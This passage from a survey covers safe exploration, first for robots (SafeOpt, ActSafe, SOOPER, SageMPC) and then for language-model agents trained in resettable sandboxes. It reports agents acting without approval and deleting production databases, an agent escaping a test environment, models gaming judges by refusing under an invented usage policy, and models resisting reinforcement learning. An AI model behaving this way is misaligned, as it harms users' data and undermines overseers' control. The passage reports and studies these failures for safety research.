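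SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the limits that the designer writes down, so a valid proof would not have prevented this crash. The researchers added a rotation limit of 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm then stayed within the limits. It increased the damping, which allowed a slightly faster response without too much rotation.

The researchers then had the quadrotor fly a one-metre-radius circle at one metre per second, with limits on both rotation and tracking error. At first it lagged behind its target and flew too small a circle, but after tuning it followed the circle much more closely. To reach higher speeds, they included speed in the Gaussian process, so that results at one speed helped predict results at similar speeds. The quadrotor reached 1.8 metres per second within both limits. The aggressive settings that worked best at the lower speed became unsafe at the higher one,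 so settings certified as safe in one situation are not necessarily safe in another.

### Learning how the robot moves

SafeOpt can test two gains directly, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network. Later methods therefore learn a model of the robot's dynamics (how its state changes after each action) and use it to predict the reward and cost of policies the robot has never tried.

Like SafeOpt, these methods are pessimistic about safety and optimistic about what the agent can learn. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the plausible models predict a cost between 10 and 30 for a new policy. The agent cannot use that policy yet, but it can use others that are safe under every plausible model, and it prefers those that lead to states where the models disagree. If new data narrow the predicted range to 15–22, the agent can use the new policy too.

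ActSafe (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that should reveal most about the dynamics. It then looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

The theory applies SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule to whole policies. A new policy counts as safe if the worst plausible cost of a known safe policy, plus an allowance for how much the two policies differ, is within the limit. With high probability, the expected cost then stays within the limit in every episode, and the agent eventually finds a policy within ε of the best one it can safely reach.

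The allowance is very large. Suppose an episode has 100 steps with a cost of at most 1 each, both Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing every action by 0.001 then gives an allowance of about 100, the highest cost an episode can have. With a slack of 5, the agent could change each action by only 0.00005. The bound on the number of episodes also grows with at least the sixth power of their length, so doubling their length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

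Instead of this rule, the practical version of ActSafe requires only that a policy's worst cost under the plausible models be within the limit, and it approximates that worst cost. With a Gaussian process as its model, ActSafe learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It had no safety costs during ten episodes of exploration, while both OPAX, an exploration method without safety limits, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism did. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, so its caution reduced performance.

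For tasks with camera images, ActSafe (As and colleagues) replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. A simulated robot had to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. ActSafe violated the cost limit much less than the methods LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA.

All the methods began with 200,000 training steps that had no penalty for unsafe actions. As and colleagues compare this to collecting data in a controlled setting and note that safety is impractical with an untrained network and no other knowledge. The experiment therefore shows safer learning only after this initial period.

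Exploring for information helped most when rewards were rare. In versions of the three tasks that gave no reward for partial progress, ActSafe did far better than an agent that only pursued reward. ActSafe exceeded the limit once, in the goal task.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

ActSafe may earn very little reward in its first stage. SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), pursues reward and information together, and falls back on a cautious policy when an action looks too risky. The designer can train this cautious policy on old data or in a simulator.

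Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy. Suppose the limit on the total is 10, the cost so far is 4, and later costs count in full. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may take the action. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the fallback policy takes over.

The agent plans its own policy in the learned model. An imagined episode ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would earn from there. If the fallback policy would earn 20 and a safe route would earn 30, the agent learns to take the safe route. The plan also includes a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

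Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that regret over N episodes is at most of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the most information the agent could gain. The bound on average regret tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N.

The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known norm bound. It also assumes that, from every state, the fallback policy has no higher expected future cost than the best safe policy. This last assumption is demanding because it also covers states that the fallback policy would never have reached by itself.

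On five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that also stayed within the limit. The other methods were SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods without a safety guarantee during learning. All started from the same cautious policy. SOOPER also stayed within the limit on a task with camera images and on one where the cautious policy came from two million recorded steps.

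The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator and roughly doubled its reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit.

A good fallback policy also speeds up learning. In one simulated task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. Agents that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned faster when they could also fall back on that policy than when they could only brake. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, even with a fallback policy to keep them safe.

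### Exploring with known dynamics

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, study a robot that has an exact model of its own motion but no map of the obstacles. The setting resembles SafeMDP's, but their algorithm, SageMPC, handles continuous motion, including speed and turning, instead of moves between grid squares.

SageMPC uses model-predictive control, which means planning a short path, following part of it and then planning again. Each round has four steps:

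1. The robot selects the best destination that might be safe according to its upper confidence bounds.
2. It looks for a place near that destination where its uncertainty is at least ε, and which it can reach and leave again by a path that its lower bounds certify as safe.
3. It drives there, takes a measurement and updates its Gaussian process.
4. It plans the next trip from where it is. If it can't find a useful measurement from there, it first returns to its initial safe region.

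The robot stops when the best destination certified as safe is at least as good as the best one that might be safe. Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never enters an unsafe state and finishes after a limited number of measurements. Its final destination is then at least as good as the best one it could safely reach with a margin of ε. Their bound on the number of measurements, unlike SafeOpt's, does not grow with the number of grid points.

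The exploration guarantee does not apply to some robots. Suppose a pendulum can turn only anticlockwise and there is an obstacle somewhere ahead. The pendulum would have to move closer to locate the obstacle, but then it could not turn back. It can stay safe by stopping early, but then it can't explore everything up to the edge of the safe region.

In simulations with ten random maps and 40 runs per task, a wheeled robot controlled by SageMPC stayed safe and explored everything it was supposed to. It explored faster when it planned from its current position instead of returning to the start after every measurement, and faster still when it used the true Lipschitz constant. The tests compared SageMPC only with versions of the same method, so they don't show whether it is better than other approaches.

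### What the benchmarks count

ActSafe and SOOPER both still use tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. In its goal task, a robot has to avoid fragile vases and marked hazard zones. It receives a cost of 1 for each step on which it touches a vase, and likewise for knocking a vase into fast motion or being inside a hazard zone.

The studies compare the average total cost per episode with a limit. If the limit is 25, an agent that spends 20 steps of every episode in hazard zones does not violate the constraint. Wendl and colleagues usually average over 128 episodes, so the average can also stay under the limit when a few episodes are very bad.

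Both studies also use RWRL, a newer suite whose tasks limit how far or how fast a robot's joints or a cart may move, and which can change the physics between training and testing. As and colleagues add a task from a 2024 benchmark for humanoid robots.

The cost in the car experiment equals the car's kinetic energy when it hits a tyre, so a crash at full speed counts for more than a gentle touch, whereas Safety Gym would count them equally.

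In Safety Gym, a method has no violations if its average cost is within a limit, whereas SageMPC must keep the robot out of unsafe places at every moment. Scores are therefore comparable only between methods with the same task, limit and starting knowledge.

### Zero observed and zero proved

A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, but these programs all depart from the algorithms in the proofs.

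| Experiment | Safety record | Main departure from the theory |
|---|---|---|
| First quadrotor study | No unsafe pair of gains in 30 | Interval fixed at 2 standard deviations |
| ActSafe, pendulum and cart | No costs during exploration | Approximate worst case |
| ActSafe, camera images | Far fewer violations than other methods | Neural networks and an unsafe warm-up |
| SOOPER | Average cost within the limit | Neural networks in place of proven bounds |
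| SageMPC, wheeled robot | No unsafe states in 40 runs per task | Interval fixed at 1.7 standard deviations |

Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a fixed interval width roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, not over all trials together. Even if the Gaussian process is correct, a pair of gains that barely meets the two-standard-deviation rule has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. For 30 such pairs, assuming independence, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 50 per cent. The actual risk was lower if most pairs were well above the threshold.

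In SageMPC's theory, too, the width must be at least the norm bound, so 1.7 standard deviations is enough only if the norm is at most about 1.7. The researchers generated the maps from a Gaussian process, so the maps may be easier to model than real terrain.

SOOPER's theory sets a weight for how much each unit of model uncertainty adds to the estimated cost. This weight is about 5,900 with a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, an interval of 2 standard deviations and a highest cost of 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. Wendl and colleagues treated the weight as adjustable in a test with a pole on a cart. Raising it made the agent keep to the limit more reliably but reduced its reward.

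Without a valid proof of safety, the evidence depends on the number of trials. After 30 independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even if each of the five training runs on the real car stayed within its limit, up to 45 per cent of such runs could exceed it, at the same confidence level.

### From simulator to robot

A simulator can provide a safe starting policy, a first model of the dynamics and a rough estimate of how quickly safety changes from one action to another, but each is only as reliable as the simulator.

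The theory behind SOOPER assumes a known bound on the simulator's error. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will stop within 2.0 metres, and the designer allows for an error of 0.3 metres. A cautious policy then brakes 2.3 metres before an obstacle. If the real floor is slippery and the car needs 2.6 metres, it hits the obstacle, even though the policy was safe for every error the designer allowed for. More simulated training would not help unless someone corrected the simulator or the error bound.

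Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies by varying the simulator's physics, such as pole length or ground friction, and adding a penalty wherever the varied simulators disagreed about the next state. In one task, they trained three policies for gaps of different sizes. SOOPER reached the best performance from each starting policy without exceeding its limit, so starting with a more cautious policy didn't reduce the final reward in that task.

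The researchers also disturbed the robot's actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within its limits, although the cautious policies had been trained without such disturbances. But these tests only transfer a policy from one simulator to another, and the researchers chose the differences between the two. The real car provides stronger evidence, because its simulator differed from reality in ways they did not choose.

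Data already recorded on the robot can reduce the dependence on a simulator. In a second experiment with the car, the cautious policy was learned from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit. However, the car had collected those data using the policy from the simulator, so its first real drives still depended on the simulator's accuracy.

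### What each method needs in advance

The methods differ mainly in what someone has to supply before the robot starts learning. A model is calibrated if its bounds contain the true dynamics with the stated probability.

| Method | Safe starting point | Knowledge of dynamics | Simulator | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on the quadrotor | One safe pair of settings | None | Not required | Before each trial |
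| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | Calibrated model that improves with data | Optional source of the policy and model | After each episode |
| SOOPER | Fallback policy that is safe under every plausible model | Calibrated model that improves with data | Optional if old data are available | After each episode |
| SageMPC | Region where the robot can stay safely | Exact equations of motion | Not required | Not required |

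SafeOpt suits a machine that already works and has only a few settings to tune. Such a machine can be easy to reset. The quadrotor experiments ran continuously without human intervention because the computer needed less than a second to choose each new pair of settings. SageMPC works well for a well-understood vehicle in an unknown place because it plans the vehicle's way back.

ActSafe and SOOPER can learn the dynamics of more complicated robots, but they need a reset after each episode. This seriously limits their use on a robot working far from people, which may have to learn how it moves during a single continuous run. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with enforcing limits in particular states and not just on the expected cost of an episode.

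## How can language-model agents gain new skills without dangerous trials?

Language-model agents can gain new skills with little danger by practising in software environments that engineers can reset, as long as nothing the agents do there affects the outside world. A language model predicts text, and it becomes an agent when other software carries out the commands it writes, such as editing a file or changing a booking. On a real system, some of those commands have effects that nobody can undo.

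### Practice with resets

In an example from Microsoft in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks a support agent to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The language model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20. On a benchmark of 507 tasks, the number it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

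Each attempt runs in an isolated environment with its own records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) explains that a second language model plays the customer, who can answer questions but cannot change records. At the end, a program checks the records, so the agent gains nothing by merely claiming to have done the task.

The agent explores because a language model picks each piece of text (a token) partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same task differ. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares a group of attempts by giving each one an advantage:

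(reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with a reward of 0, the successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the failures get −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards give no training signal. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rewards also give no signal when all the attempts are identical.

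Resets make every mistake inside the environment recoverable. An agent that wipes a database loses one attempt and starts the next with an intact copy. But if a wiped database and an unfinished form both score 0, training gives the agent no reason to avoid one more than the other, so the designer has to give the wiped database a lower score.

The pretrained model has already learned from human text roughly what commands do and how people use them, so some of its first attempts succeed. If it succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts would contain a success less than 1 per cent of the time, and learning would be very slow.

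### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Many training methods also penalise the agent for departing from a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the objective as the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses of the model in training. Training software usually applies the penalty token by token, as β times the difference between the two log-probabilities. If a token's probability rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the difference is log 50, or 3.9. With β = 0.1, the model loses 0.39 each time it produces that token.

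The policy that maximises this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

the same form as ANCHOR's rule for leaving a pretrained robot policy. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

The penalty matters most when the reward comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict which responses people prefer. The model is most reliable for responses like those in its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the agent's responses close to that data, so the agent is less likely to find responses that score well only because of an error in the reward model.

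Penalizing responses according to how rare they are in the reference model works like the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning, which lowers the value of actions that the data covers poorly. However, rarity is only a rough sign of uncertainty. Suppose the reference model gives one response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model scores that response 1.0 and every other response 0.6.

| β | Probability of the rare response after training |
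|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% |

The designer wants a β of 0.10 or more if the high score is an error, but 0.02 if the response is a better solution that the model rarely finds. The formula is the same in both cases, so the penalty cannot block exploits without also holding back rare new skills.

### When the penalty helps

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed penalty for moving away from a reference model with two looser versions. Dividing the penalty's weight, β, by 2 in the second stage of training, by 3 in the third and so on gave notably better results than leaving it fixed. Keeping β constant but replacing the reference model with the latest version at each stage worked better still. According to the paper, a new reference keeps the agent close to the good region it has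 just found, whereas a weaker penalty alone does not.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes how, once training with a penalty has nearly converged, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return, which includes the penalty.

Adding the reference-model penalty does not always help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score well with a small judge model, then graded the results with a stronger judge. When the small judge scored without reasoning first, its scores kept rising while the stronger judge's began to fall. The researchers left out the penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

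Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got high marks from the stronger judge too, but they had learned to do so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it and then praising their own refusal. One small model used this strategy to beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

A more direct remedy is to correct the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read training attempts and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training and better final results than using the reward model alone. They also note that training can run much longer on rewards a program can verify than on learned ones.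 A check of final booking records is a verifiable reward, so it reduces the need for the reference-model penalty.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness that remains even with a fairly strict limit on the agent's divergence from the reference model. The reference model only imitates people, so an agent can stay close to it and still do things people never would. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the reference model gives it a probability of 1 per cent because its data do not rule it out. The agent can then take the action 1 per cent of the time without any penalty.

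New situations make this worse. An imitator that has never seen how people act after some event has to treat many kinds of behaviour as possible, especially simple ones. Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealised imitator, that an agent can wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then switch to a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. The switch adds to the KL divergence only once. If a program needs 20 extra bits to describe the switch, the total divergence is at most about 14 nats, however long the agent follows the new policy. More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

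They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral, which played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a total KL budget of 20 per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. The first few silent turns used up much of the budget, but after that the reference model assigned silence a high probability. Another language model chose the original teacher over the trained one in 89 per cent of comparisons. The result is far from catastrophic, but it shows how small a KL budget an agent needs to switch to simple behaviour that a human teacher would hardly ever show.

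The researchers had first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a strategy that earned so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never made progress.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human demonstrator assigns to it. If three plausible models give an action 30, 20 and 0 per cent, its probability is 0 and the agent cannot take it. When the models differ, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. They had no practical way to compute this model, so they did not test it.

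### Where the theory stops fitting

SafeOpt and the theorems about asking a mentor need a measure of distance under which situations close together have similar outcomes. Researchers have not agreed on such a measure for software, where changing a few characters can turn a harmless command into a destructive one.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built pairs of environments that illustrate this. One pair recreates a 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The project's tests use the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Agents wiped the production data in about half of their runs in the first version and in none of 15 runs in the second. A measure of how similar the files look would rate the two versions as very similar.

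Safe sets also depend on confidence bounds that hold with a stated probability, and a language model's confidence has no such guarantee. In the CoinRun experiments, an agent that asked for help at random did better than one that asked when it was uncertain. Bonagiri (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, adds that uncertainty compounds over many steps. An agent may also be confident only because it has not noticed the danger.

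Finally, a reset restores only what is inside the environment, and an agent may get out. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### Recognising actions that cannot be undone

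Current agents often miss irreversible harm. Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 reported incidents and used them to test agents based on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 1 per cent of runs without the hazard. The tests covered only situations that had already gone wrong, so these rates do not measure how often agents cause harm in everyday work.

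*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) covers harmless requests more broadly, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one example, three of four coding products deleted an old settings file without the user's authorisation.

Telling agents about a hazard helps them a great deal in avoiding harm. In a separate test where harm was much more common, Wang and colleagues followed each tool's output with a warning that named the hazard and its consequence. Harm fell for all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm was between 83 and 98 per cent. These agents could usually avoid the mistake once they knew about the danger, but someone had to identify the danger before writing the warning.

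Another approach is to label tools in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates 536 tools on five levels, from those that change nothing to those that, for example, send content to outsiders. An action counts as exactly reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the same user can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A gate requires approval before any action in the top three levels.

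Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when the gate would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. The gate covered the 11 extra actions because it treats web visits as a possible way for data to leak. Both would have required approval about 1.6 times per harmless run.

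The labels are uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were higher. The replay also cannot show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and blocks an action if its program finds no adequate way to reverse it. The program searches a hand-written list of which tools undo which others and scores each step in the reversal between 0 and 1. The lowest score becomes the total. Two steps with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 give 0.60, below the threshold of 0.80, so the program refuses the action. This resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a robot be able to return home, but it replaces probabilities with scores that a person assigns.

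The gate improved the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. It raised four weaker models' scores on airline bookings by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest model did worse with the gate on every task type, and its score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Some tasks require an irreversible action, so an agent that may never take such actions cannot complete them. The scores measure task completion and don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

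### Undoing and rehearsing

A saved copy does not always make an action reversible. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a whole file to its earlier state erased edits that someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept those edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but the program left overlapping edits unresolved. With a database, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check of the final state alone would have missed the loss.

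Agents can learn to repair damage better. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons of recovery plans and trained a model to predict which plan people would prefer. On 50 tasks that began after harm had occurred, an agent that used this model to choose among its plans scored 120 Elo points above the basic agent, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons.

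People often disagreed about what made a good recovery, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones. The method also assumes that some other program has already detected the harm.

An agent can also rehearse an action in a world model, a program that predicts what the action would do. In *R-WoM* (2025), the agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts a few steps ahead for each, and the agent uses these predictions to choose one.

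Evidence is mixed on whether simulating actions before taking them helps agents. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) presents a model that predicts how Word, Excel and PowerPoint will look after an action, and reports that such simulations can substantially improve an agent's decisions. But *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents simulate actions first and found that they used this option poorly. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), agents that already had tutorials gained little from simulation. That system's instructions allowed a simulated result to count as feasible but not as verified.

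This is a sensible precaution because a world model can only predict dangers that it represents. If it omits the link between the Replit project's tests and the production database, it will predict that running the tests is harmless.

### Asking first, or stopping

In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm actions. Tracking where data came from and where they went had the same result. Checks that only matched the text of an action were weaker because rephrased attacks got past some of them.

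Asking a person to confirm a destructive action works only if the request reaches someone. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines 1,000 collections of agent tools and finds 19 in which some tools request a person's confirmation by default before a destructive action. In 13 of these, at least one tool goes ahead without confirmation if the program running the agent cannot pass the request on.

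Frequent questions also take up people's time, and users may start to approve requests without reading them. At 1.6 questions per run, an agent that does 100 tasks a day would ask 160 questions. Fixed rules about which actions need approval have an advantage over letting the agent decide, because they still work when the agent has not noticed a problem.

An agent can also stop without asking. Bonagiri told agents based on 12 models that they could quit if they lacked confidence, and tested them with tools simulated by a language model. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But an agent that quits learns nothing about the task it left, so it still needs a sandbox, a demonstration or an approved trial to acquire the missing skill.

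### Does counting accidents capture the problem?

Safety Gym and similar benchmarks count how often an agent breaks a constraint while it learns. Alignment researchers have debated whether these counts adequately measure safe exploration in capable agents that decide for themselves how to explore.

Critics distinguish random exploration from learned exploration. If an otherwise safe agent explores by occasionally taking a random action, engineers can make its exploration safe on average by making the environment safe. A more capable agent explores as part of pursuing its goal, so engineers can't treat its exploration separately from the rest of its behaviour.

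Such an agent also seeks only information that serves the goal it has already learned. Suppose designers train an agent to reach the end of a maze, but a green arrow always marks the end during training, so the agent learns to look for the arrow instead. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, exploring makes the agent better at finding the arrow. It has no reason to try both places to find out which one the designers meant, and it could pursue the wrong goal indefinitely while avoiding every collision.

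The critics also question what "accident" means. If an accident is an outcome the agent did not intend, then avoiding accidents is just competence, and a competent agent with the wrong goal would have none. If an accident is any outcome with a low score, the term covers nearly every failure in a new situation.

Defenders of the usual definition reply that it makes sense to an engineer, who wants a self-driving car to learn to drive without ever crashing. They also distinguish exploration within an episode, which the agent controls, from exploration across episodes, which the training algorithm controls. Training rewards the agent only for what it does within an episode, so by default it has no reason to influence exploration across episodes. They add that an agent uncertain about its goal would investigate the goal too, because the answer would be valuable. The critics accept the last point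 but doubt that anyone knows how to give an agent the right uncertainty.

Another defence is that regret already includes catastrophes. If one catastrophe outweighs every other loss, an algorithm with low regret has to avoid it. This is true only if the reward used to measure regret reflects what people care about, and the maze agent has learned something else.

*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a forum post, extends the idea of safe exploration to corrigibility. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people shut it down or modify it. The post treats creating an incorrigible system as an irreversible mistake, like starting a nuclear war. On this view, an agent that explored safely enough would avoid all such mistakes.

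The claim that agents do not influence exploration across episodes is now less certain. Jang and colleagues trained language models to avoid certain high-reward behaviour, and the models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to elicit it. No one has shown that a model would do this successfully without such training.

Counting harm still captures a large part of the problem for present agents. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, there was no attacker, and the agent did its task but missed an ordinary hazard. However, one of the defenders agreed that the engineer's definition does not suit very powerful systems. If an agent may have learned the wrong goal, designers would also need tests in which the intended goal and the likely wrong one lead to different actions, such as a maze where the arrow is no longer at the end.
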